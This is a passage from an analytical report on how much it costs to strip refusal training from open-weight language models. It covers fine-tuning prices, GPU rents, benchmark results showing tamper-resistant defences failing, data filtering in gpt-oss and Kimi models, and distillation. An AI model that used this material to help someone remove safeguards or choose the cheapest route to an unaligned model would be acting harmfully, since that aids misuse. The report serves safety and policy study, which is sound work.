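The evidence of a fall is better for larger models. Lermen and colleagues spent at most $200 on a 70-billion-parameter model, and *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* reported a cost of $9 for gpt-oss-120b in 2026. Both figures include the cost of examples. If the earlier cost was close to $200, it fell about 20-fold even though the later model was larger. But the 2026 researchers only needed to weaken refusals, and gpt-oss-120b is unusually cheap to train for its size.

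The wait for a ready-made copy without safeguards may also have shortened. Volkov counted 20 days from the release of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 to the first high-quality public copy without refusals. A commercial service offered GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed three days after the model's release in 2026. Two cases can't establish a trend, but people who already have software that removes one model's safeguards should need less time for the next.

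### The yardstick decides whether the cost rose or fell

The published cost of removing safeguards from the best open-weight models has risen, from under $200 for Llama 2 in 2023 to under $500 for Kimi K2.5 in April 2026 and about $1,200 for GLM-5.3 later that year. These are still small sums, and the later models are far more capable.

The cost increase can become a decrease when measured per parameter, depending on whether we count all of a model's parameters or only those it uses for each token. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for any one token, while Llama 2 uses all 70 billion of its parameters.

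| Yardstick | Llama 2, 2023 | Kimi K2.5, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $200 | $500 | 2.5 times higher |
| Cost per billion parameters | $2.90 | $0.50 | 5.7 times lower |
| Cost per billion parameters in use at a time | $2.90 | $15.60 | 5.5 times higher |

The amount of arithmetic in training depends on the parameters in use, so by the last measure the methods seem to have become less efficient. But all the parameters have to fit in memory, which takes 13 GPUs. Renting those for ten hours at a hypothetical $3 per GPU-hour would cost $390. If the evaluators kept all 13 running during their ten hours of work, most of the bill could have paid for GPUs that sat idle while someone wrote and fixed code.

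The changes in the table are inexact because both dollar figures are upper limits. For example, the total could have risen ninefold, from $50 in 2023 to $450 in 2026, or fallen by almost half, from $190 to $100. The 2023 figure also includes the cost of generating examples, while the 2026 figure covers only computing.

The cost has fallen much more clearly for someone who needs only a fixed level of ability, because smaller models now match earlier, larger ones. Volkov lists three models that each scored about 68% on the same knowledge test. The first had 65 billion parameters, the next eight billion and the last 3.8 billion, a 17-fold decrease. By mid-2024, someone satisfied with the ability of a leading open model from early 2023 could therefore use a model whose refusals cost less than 50 cents to remove.

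Total cost is the most useful measure of who can afford to produce an unaligned model near the frontier. Judging whether the methods have improved requires comparing GPU-hours for the same model, examples and result, and no two published studies allow that comparison.

### Cheaper chips, but not cheaper rents in 2026

The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. That is slightly faster than the 40% a year analysts have often assumed. Growth was only about 6% a year until mid-2024, then jumped to roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's newest generation of chips.

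These figures use purchase prices and the chips' theoretical top speeds. Someone removing refusals is more likely to rent chips, and rental prices can move differently. The most widely quoted rental price is for Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100. IntuitionLabs cites a fall in the price of short-term H100 contracts from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.83 in February 2026, a factor of about 1.5 a year, which is much the same as for purchases.

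H100 rents then rose as demand caught up with supply. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% increase and attributed the shortage partly to soaring use of Anthropic's Claude and of open models, including Kimi K2.5. The same demand raised the price of memory chips. By mid-October, an index of actual H100 transactions was at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Akash, a marketplace for rented computing, listed an average of $2.73 in early November.

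These sources measure different kinds of contract, so the small differences between them mean little. Together they suggest that the long fall in rents stopped in 2026.

This hardly affects the cost of removal, since a 40% rise would add $1 to a $2.50 job and $200 to a $500 one. Older chips have also become cheap. At Akash's November price of $1.49 an hour for an A100, and with no improvement in method, Volkov's 45-minute run would cost about $1.12, down from at most $2.50, and Taori and colleagues' 24 GPU-hours would cost about $36, down from at most $100.

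### How fast training methods improve

Researchers usually measure progress in training methods by how much less computing it takes each year to train a model from scratch to a given ability. The standard estimate, from 2024, is that the computing needed falls about threefold a year. Bengio and colleagues give the estimate's range as two- to sixfold.

Newer estimates are mostly higher and very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about sixfold, but its results range from no improvement to 50-fold across model families. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2- and 50-fold. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites published estimates from 3- to 60-fold.

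These differences soon become enormous. Over three years, a threefold yearly gain compounds to 27-fold and a tenfold one to 1,000-fold.

According to Epoch AI, the estimates are so poor because developers often keep secret how much computing they use for training, and because models outgrow each benchmark too quickly for anyone to track progress on it for long. One common approach fits a line to the few models that reached the same ability at different dates, which in one case gave an estimated improvement of 30,000-fold a year. The estimates also assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. One critic calculated that correcting for this could make the estimated rate as much as nine times slower.

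*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, it attributes about threefold a year to better algorithms. This agrees with the 2024 estimate, but it is only a partial check because it concerns the cost of using models, not training them.

### Why removal need not follow the same rates

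Many of the improvements that cut the cost of training a model from scratch don't make it cheaper to remove refusals, because that work starts with a finished model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments on methods introduced since 2012, in which most of the gain in efficiency came from two changes: the switch to the type of network that language models now use, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. Developers make both choices before training begins, so a person who downloads the model gets a more capable model but can't use these changes again to make fine-tuning cheaper.

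The gains also depend on the scale of training. In the same experiments, the newer type of network was about 6 times as efficient as the older one in a run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times as large. If the pattern continued, the newer network would be more than 20,000 times as efficient at 10²³ operations. One pass in the earlier fine-tuning example takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than a hundred-thousandth as many. An average yearly rate drawn from the largest training runs could therefore greatly overstate the gains for a small job. The pattern is uncertain, though, because the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ operations.

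A rate for models of fixed size trained on fixed data would be a closer match. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts that rate at only about 1.6-fold a year. It still describes training from scratch, but it excludes the savings from switching to a smaller model or better training text.

Epoch AI suspects that better data accounts for most of the measured progress in training from scratch. The amount of data needed to remove safeguards has fallen too, though not steadily. The supervised studies used about 18,000 examples, then 5,000, then 51, but Qi and colleagues had already shown in 2023 that ten could be enough, so the later decline partly reflects researchers discovering that they had never needed so many. Some safeguards that go beyond refusal training take no more data to remove. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that fine-tuning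 on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading "unlearning" methods, which try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge.

Once removing safeguards takes only ten examples and a few minutes of training, better methods can't reduce the work much further. The remaining time goes to loading the model, adapting the software and repeating failed attempts, which depends more on the model's size and the person's skill than on training efficiency. Developers can also try to make removal harder by designing safeguards that resist it, whereas nobody designs models to be expensive to train from scratch.

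Predictions that ignore these differences don't match the published figures. Multiplying 1.4 for hardware by 3 for methods gives a 4.2-fold fall in cost each year. At that rate, Lermen and colleagues' $200 would fall to about $68 for a 70-billion-parameter model by July 2024 and to between $5 and $6 by April 2026. Volkov's figure was already below $2.50 in July 2024, partly because it left out the cost of the examples. The figures for small models then stayed roughly level for two years.

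The rates for training from scratch do apply to someone who wants to avoid safeguards by training a new model. If matching a particular frontier model costs $300 million today, and each year hardware improves 1.5-fold and training methods improve threefold, matching it would cost about $3.3 million in three years. If methods improved tenfold a year instead, it would cost about $90,000. Both figures are far above the cost of removing refusals from an open-weight model of the same ability, if one existed by then.

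## Safeguards built to survive tampering, and the price they add

The removal prices so far are mostly for ordinary refusal training, which developers did not design to withstand an owner who changes the weights. Researchers have also built safeguards that are meant to withstand such changes. They judge these safeguards by tamper resistance, which is how much modification a safeguard survives before the blocked behaviour returns, usually measured in training steps. Each step uses computing power, so the number of steps can be roughly converted into dollars.

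### Two ways to make removal harder

One strategy is to train the model so that later changes don't restore harmful behaviour. During training, the developer practises attacks by copying the model, retraining the copy on harmful examples for a few steps and measuring how harmful it has become. The developer then adjusts the original so that the same retraining would have less effect. Some versions instead make harmful retraining ruin the model's general abilities. All these methods leave the dangerous knowledge in the weights, so defences against retraining failed against simpler changes when Kuo and colleagues tested them.

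The other strategy is data filtering, which removes harmful material from the training data so that the model has no harmful knowledge to recover. A developer has to do it early, because a model picks up most of its knowledge in the first and longest stage of training, and Casper and colleagues note that removing knowledge afterwards is difficult. If the filter fails, the developer may not find out until the end of a long training run, and may then have to pay to train the model again from scratch.

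### Every model in TamperBench gave way

Researchers who propose a defence usually choose their own tests for it. They often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but other teams broke the best defences in several hundred steps. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test all defences against the same attacks.

They applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models with at most eight billion parameters. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 with a published defence. Two of the nine attacks used harmless training data, to imitate a company that weakens a model's safeguards by accident. For each model and attack, software tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that stayed within the limit described earlier, a loss of no more than a tenth of the knowledge score. The harm scores are StrongREJECT ratings, from 0 to 1.

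Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The attacker's choice of method mattered little. The six methods that retrained models on harmful data averaged between 0.76 and 0.84, so a developer gains little by blocking just one of them.

Of the five published defences, TAR, which uses practice attacks, reduced the worst score most, by 0.12, but it also made the model much less useful to ordinary users. Before anyone attacked it, the TAR model scored about 18% on the knowledge test, against about 45% for the same model without the defence. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. The attack was also easier than the rules suggest, because it only had to preserve the ability that TAR had left.

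Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three 8-billion-parameter models. On the two chat models, four of the defences left the average harm score within 0.04 of the undefended one. Two others cut the Llama models' knowledge scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, but the models still averaged at least 0.70 for harm after tampering. TAR lowered the average harm score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

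The defences did better against a much weaker attack that used at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful examples. With carefully chosen settings, one defence cut a Qwen model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. This could help a company that lets customers fine-tune its models and worries about a few harmful examples hidden among many harmless ones. It doesn't help against someone who has the weights and can use as many harmful examples as they like.

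These defences add very little to the financial cost of removing safeguards. Volkov fine-tuned a model of this size for less than 50 cents, so trying 40 settings at that price would cost less than $20.

Larger models were no harder to change. With only 64 harmful examples, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for a smaller Qwen model. The larger models had no special defence, so these results don't show how well one would work at that size, but they give no reason to expect size alone to help.

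### Filtering held for 10,000 steps

TamperBench covers only safeguards that make a model refuse. The best evidence on filtering training data comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove biology that could be relevant to weapons.

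The filter first flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. A small language model then selected which of the flagged documents to remove. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. A stricter version skipped the language model and removed every flagged document, 8% to 9% of the total, including many harmless ones.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. They scored close to chance on the harder of two tests of the filtered biology, in which a model can't compare the possible answers. The researchers chose their tests carefully because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test.

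The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models still showed substantial resistance, more than ten times as much as earlier defences. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a rival defence that scrambles a model's internal state on dangerous subjects.

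The computing for this attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours. At the specialist rental rates quoted earlier, $1.99 to $6.79 per GPU-hour, that costs $68 to $231, so $200 is a reasonable round figure. This doesn't cover fully breaking the filter, because the researchers stopped at 10,000 steps, before the knowledge was fully restored. But O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps can run several thousand more at very little extra cost.

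O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the main obstacle. Their attack used 24,453 existing biology documents from a larger project by other researchers. That project cost more than $200,000, but it also produced test questions and covered other subjects, so the biology documents cost less. They think an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert time on high-quality data. Truly dangerous material could be harder to collect than the fairly harmless substitute they used. However, nobody has measured how good the data has to be, and an attacker who finds a ready-made collection pays nothing for it.

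When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it could use the passage about as well as an unfiltered model could, even without further training. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied text together. The researchers argue that a person who can find the right passage doesn't need the model much. This is convincing for single facts, but less so for a task that draws on dozens of papers, where a capable model could save a non-expert a lot of work.

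The experiment also did not test frontier models, the most important case. Its models were small, had not been trained as chatbots and were weaker than other models of their size. A frontier model might work out some of the missing knowledge from related science that the filter let through. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models need more extensive filtering.

### A lighter filter in OpenAI's open model

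OpenAI had already filtered the training data for a much larger model, gpt-oss, removing text on hazardous biology and cutting several other biology collections by about half. Wallace and colleagues checked the effect of halving those collections by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that was trained on the full collections. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so the halving seems to have made little difference.

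One likely reason is that a model can learn a subject from half the text about it. *Deep Ignorance* used a stricter filter meant to remove all of that text. The gpt-oss result is therefore evidence against light filtering, but weaker evidence about thorough filtering.

This comparison was a small part of OpenAI's worst-case test, which assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The modified gpt-oss beat the closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's biology tests and trailed it on the rest. In outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio, the modified model did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1.

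Extra training helped even less with hacking. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking exercises, so there were no refusals to remove. The modified model's gains on professional-level puzzles were within the margin of error, and it completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as stopping too early or managing time badly. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers concluded the modified model did not reach the "High" level in either field. In biology, a model reaches that level when it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

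The test supports OpenAI's decision to release that model, but it provides little evidence about tamper resistance, because the model's own ability, rather than its safeguards, limited the attacker. This kind of safety disappears as open models improve. The researchers also list ways a real attacker might do better, including larger training sets, better software tools and training on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. They warn against judging each new model only by how much it adds to the open models already available, because small additions could still accumulate to a dangerous level.

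### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot AI filtered hacking-related material out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model near the frontier. It released the model in October 2026 and published the weights in November. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its ability to find and exploit security flaws had risen steadily during the further training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot traced the rise to security material in the general training text and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

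Moonshot then measured the effect, which few developers have done in public. Its internal test gives a model three attempts to write a working attack on recently disclosed flaws in real software.

| Model | Tasks solved within three attempts |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the security data | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |

The score for Kimi K3 comes from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Later training added 57.5 percentage points, and removing the security data reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

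If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%. An attacker would then need about 2.4 attempts for each success instead of 1.8, and would pay roughly 28% more for computing. Real tasks differ a great deal in difficulty, so the exact figure means little, but a safeguard that adds so little cost won't put many people off.

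No published test measures how much further training it would take to recover the lost 9.5 points. An attacker who tried probably couldn't gain much more than that. Moonshot also applied the filter only to the later stages of training, and K3.1 Pro kept whatever Kimi K3 had already learned.

The small effect fits a question that Casper and colleagues had listed as open before the release, which was whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as hacking is to defensive security. A programmer who understands how software fails can often work out how to attack it, and the same may be true of a model.

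Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), and that closed models at least three months old were still ahead. An outside test roughly supports this. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the filtered model matched an Anthropic model from June 2026 on three new simulated networks, and neither completed the hardest one. Moonshot therefore seems to have met its modest goal, but the filtered model was still the first open-weight model to reach that level.

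### What three years of protection would take

Suppose a developer wants to keep anyone with $10,000 to spend from breaking a safeguard for three years. Computing gets cheaper during that time, so the safeguard has to cost more than $10,000 to break at the start:

cost to break today = budget × (yearly fall in cost)^years

If only chips improve, by 1.4 times a year, costs fall 2.7-fold in three years, so a safeguard must cost about $27,000 to break today to still cost $10,000 to break then. If chips and training methods together improve 4.2 times a year, costs fall 74-fold and the safeguard must cost about $740,000 to break today. These amounts are roughly 140 and 3,700 times the $200 of computing in *Deep Ignorance*.

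That $200 was for a model with about seven billion parameters, and breaking a larger model should cost more. A simple way to describe the increase is:

C = C₀ × (N ÷ N₀)^k

Here C₀ is the known cost for a model with N₀ parameters, C is the cost for a model with N parameters, and k determines how fast the cost grows with model size. A model ten times as large costs ten times as much to break if k is 1, and a hundred times as much if k is 2. The table gives the k that a safeguard needs to meet the three-year target if breaking it at seven billion parameters costs $200, as it does today, or a hypothetical $10,000.

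| Size of model | From $200, costs fall 1.4 times a year | From $200, 4.2 times a year | From $10,000, 1.4 times a year | From $10,000, 4.2 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 2.1 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 700 billion | 1.1 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 2.8 trillion | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

No published study appears to have measured k for any tamper-resistant safeguard. A reasonable first guess is about 1, because the computing needed to train on each token is proportional to the number of parameters. Volkov's times for removing ordinary refusals fit that value almost exactly, at five GPU-minutes for eight billion parameters and 45 for 70 billion. If k is 1, breaking a filter like the one in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $80,000 in a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, which is about three times the $27,000 target but only a ninth of the $740,000 one.

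Even 1 may be too high. Larger models tend to learn from fewer examples, so an attacker might need fewer tokens to restore the missing knowledge. If the cost depends only on the parameters a model uses for each token, the $200 rises to only about $900 for Kimi K2.5, though the attacker would still need enough GPUs to hold the whole model.

### Where the projection could be wrong

The 4.2-fold rate is probably too fast for this purpose, because it describes training from scratch. Replacing the threefold rate with the rate for fixed models and data, about 1.6-fold a year, gives a combined rate of about 2.2-fold and lowers the target to roughly $112,000. GPU rents also rose in 2026, so even the slower 1.4-fold rate may not hold every year.

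The projection also counts only the cost of computing. If O'Brien and colleagues are right about the data, a thorough filter already costs more than $10,000 to undo, whatever the size of the model. If good data costs $30,000, for example, the $10,000 budget will be too small, however cheap chips become, until expert labour gets cheaper or somebody shares a suitable collection. This is the best argument that filtering is stronger than it looks from the $200 figure, but nobody has measured what the data would cost.

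The outlook is worse still because people can share a model once its safeguard is broken, just as they share models without refusals. A safeguard therefore has to withstand the richest person or group willing to share the model, and $10,000 is a low estimate of what they could spend. A thousand people could also pool $740 each to meet the $740,000 target.

An attacker can also avoid a safeguard by training an equally good model without it, and the cost of doing so limits what anyone would spend on breaking the safeguard. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained on 550 billion tokens, about 1,800 times as many as the attack used, so at the same cost per token an attacker could train a new one for about $360,000. That is less than half of the $740,000 target. If the cost of training from scratch falls by a factor of 4.2 each year, it will be under $5,000 in three years, and even a perfect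 safeguard on such a small model would not stop an attacker with $10,000. For a frontier model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, this limit is too high to matter.

For frontier models, the easier way to get around filtering is to download a different model. OpenAI found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of its biology tests, so even a perfect filter in gpt-oss would have done little to stop someone who could use the other model. Filtering protects the public only until a competitor releases an unfiltered model of the same ability. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, so a developer that filters when its competitors don't may gain only months of protection.

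### The case for safeguards that only buy time

A delay can still help if software companies use it to fix the flaws that the new models find, or if governments use it to prepare for an ability before everyone has it. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as this kind of advance notice, and a filter that withstands tampering can lengthen the lag. Moonshot makes the related argument that dangerous abilities should spread gradually, and that open models meanwhile help defenders check old software that rarely gets a security review.

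Filtering also puts little burden on the developer. O'Brien and colleagues spent less than 1% of their training computing on it and saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects, whereas several defences in TamperBench badly damaged the models they were meant to protect. Because the burden is so small, a filter doesn't have to last three years to be worthwhile. It would also make stolen weights more expensive to misuse, since a thief can't extract knowledge that the model never learned.

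Filtering seems to work best where the extra cost matters least. Its strongest results are in biology, where an attacker also needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill, and someone who can afford those may not be put off by another $10,000. A hacker needs little more than a computer and a capable model, so a higher price for the model would matter more. But in the one published test on a frontier-size model, filtering removed only about a tenth of the model's hacking ability.

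## Obtaining the weights, running them and finding the skill

Removing a model's refusals is useful only to someone who can get a capable model and run it. Getting and running a small open-weight model is nearly free. With the largest models, the hardware needed to run them soon costs more than removing the refusals, and setting them up takes skill that most people lack.

### Four ways to get a capable model

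| Route | What it costs | What the person gets |
|---|---|---|
| Download an open-weight model | A few hours of downloading | The whole model, some months behind the best closed ones |
| Distil a closed model | Queries to the closed model, a second model to train, and the computing to train it | Some of the closed model's skills |
| Steal a closed model's weights | No published price; it depends on the developer's security | The whole model |
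| Train from scratch | Hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model | A new model, if the training succeeds |

Downloading is by far the cheapest way to get a whole model. Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot released in July 2026, takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), which would take about 35 hours to download on a home connection of 100 megabits per second. Rented machines in data centres are faster. *White-Box Attacks on the Best Open-Weight Model* reports that downloading Kimi K2.5 took about an hour on a weekday and three and a half hours at the weekend.

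Moonshot requires companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year to reach an agreement with it before using K3 commercially. This gives Moonshot some say over large hosting companies, but a criminal with a private copy can ignore the requirement.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Someone who relies on downloads has to wait for an open model with the ability they want. Estimates of the wait range from about two to ten months, largely because researchers use different tests.

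One of the longer estimates comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government. In May 2026, CAISI (2026) put the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the best US models. Its method treats models like students sitting the same exam. Each question has a difficulty, each model has an ability, and the difference between them determines the chance of a correct answer:

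chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI estimated these scores from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. The leading model, GPT-5.5, scored 460 points higher on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. If DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 20% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have a chance of about 76%.

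DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only two months. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. The DeepSeek model matched GPT-5.5 at 96% on one mathematics competition, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a programming test that CAISI keeps private, and 32% to its 71% on hacking exercises. A developer can choose to report the benchmarks on which its model does well, and public questions can end up in training data. CAISI works for a government with a stake in the comparison, but it committed to its set of tests before seeing the results. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models trailing by roughly 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

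More recent figures for the best open model are lower. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a score on a general index to when the weights of an open model with the same score became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so release-day figures understate the usual lag. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind at release, and Amazon Ergo, the leading US open-weight model, was 175.

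These figures compare open models with only the best closed model. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) cites a related index on which Kimi K3.1 Pro was already ahead of some other leading closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. However, Raschka counts only models that the public can use, and developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

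Several other groups have measured the lag. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looked at hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that open and closed models can finish, and Epoch AI used its own general index.

| Source | What it measured | Lag |
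|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five fields, with some private tests | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index | About 3 months |

UK AISI's range is wide because open models did worse on longer tasks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking exercises but nearly seven months behind on a simulated attack with many steps. UK AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests.

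A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference on the hardest tasks. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3 on a simulated company network that takes an attacker 32 steps to work through. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models reached 28.5. GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged to be probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it came out, reached step 11.

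The difference was larger when the testers asked models to write attacks on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The best US models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. K3 did complete the attack on the whole simulated network in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. Someone who wants help with hacking may therefore need to spend almost nothing to remove K3's refusals. The testers switched off the US models' external filters to measure the models' full ability, but the public versions keep those filters.

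Open models improved quickly after that test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment, published in October, in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. After testing Kimi K3.1 Pro, AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same while the hacking ability available to everyone had increased.

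The lag was a much larger obstacle in 2023. Across four tests, SemiAnalysis gave Llama 2 an average score of 39.9, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was not the best closed model of the time. Lermen and colleagues spent $200 on removing Llama 2's refusals and got a model that was far behind a cheap commercial service. Removing the refusals from Kimi K3.1 Pro produces a model that, by Raschka's measure, would have led the field three months ago.

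### What distillation adds

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. The developer sends questions to the teacher, keeps its best answers and uses them as training examples. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that distillation is routine inside AI companies and common in academic research. Google, for example, distils its cheaper Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models.

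Distilling a particular skill can be cheap. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Assuming 5,000 tokens per answer and a price of $60 per million tokens, the 5,000 answers would have cost $1,500.

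However, the university started with a strong open model. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and training the student still takes computing power. It is also a poor way to get dangerous knowledge directly, because the teacher's safeguards still apply to every question and the provider can ban the customer. Distillation is more likely to transfer general skills, such as programming and long reasoning, that are useful for both harmful and harmless work.

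Companies distil models on a large scale and publish the results for anyone to download, so most people who want an unaligned model don't need to distil anything themselves.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. MeriTalk lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They make nearly all the Chinese models discussed here. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 the companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in millions of interactions. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the companies spread their requests across many accounts and platforms.

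At a hypothetical $15 per million tokens, ten billion tokens would cost $150,000, a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions of dollars it takes to develop a leading model. The agencies' claim in AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns* that distillation saves time and money is therefore plausible. But we can't tell from the number of tokens how much they improved the Chinese models.

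A US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, and the Reuters report includes no measurement to support either. The best evidence would come from comparing two models that differ only in whether they were trained on American models' outputs, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison at this scale.

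Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent US developers, in turn, now build products on Chinese open models.

If distillation is the main reason open models keep up, American companies could lengthen the lag by detecting and blocking it. Blocking it would have less effect if distillation is one factor among many, and it would have no effect on models that people have already downloaded.

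A White House memo, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, says that distillation lets foreign companies strip security protocols from the resulting models. This is true but overstates the role of distillation, because anyone can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, whether or not its developer distilled it from an American one.

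### Running the model

The Kimi K2.5 experimenter rented five Nvidia H200 GPUs for a total of $18 an hour. Five were enough because each H200 has more memory than the 80-gigabyte chips in the earlier estimates, and Moonshot stores most of the model at four bits per number. At that price, running the model for 28 hours costs $504, about the most that the Kimi K2.5 evaluators spent on removing its refusals. Running it nonstop for 30 days costs about $13,000.

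Kimi K3 is larger, at 1.56 terabytes, and would need at least 12 H200s, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. Servers usually hold eight GPUs, so a renter would probably need two servers, or 16 GPUs.

| Model and machine | Cost per hour | Thirty days without a break |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, home computer | About 5 cents of electricity | About $32 |
| 70 billion parameters, one rented GPU | $1.99 to $6.79 | $1,400 to $4,900 |
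| Kimi K2.5, five rented GPUs | $18 | About $13,000 |
| Kimi K3, 16 rented GPUs | About $58 | About $41,000 |

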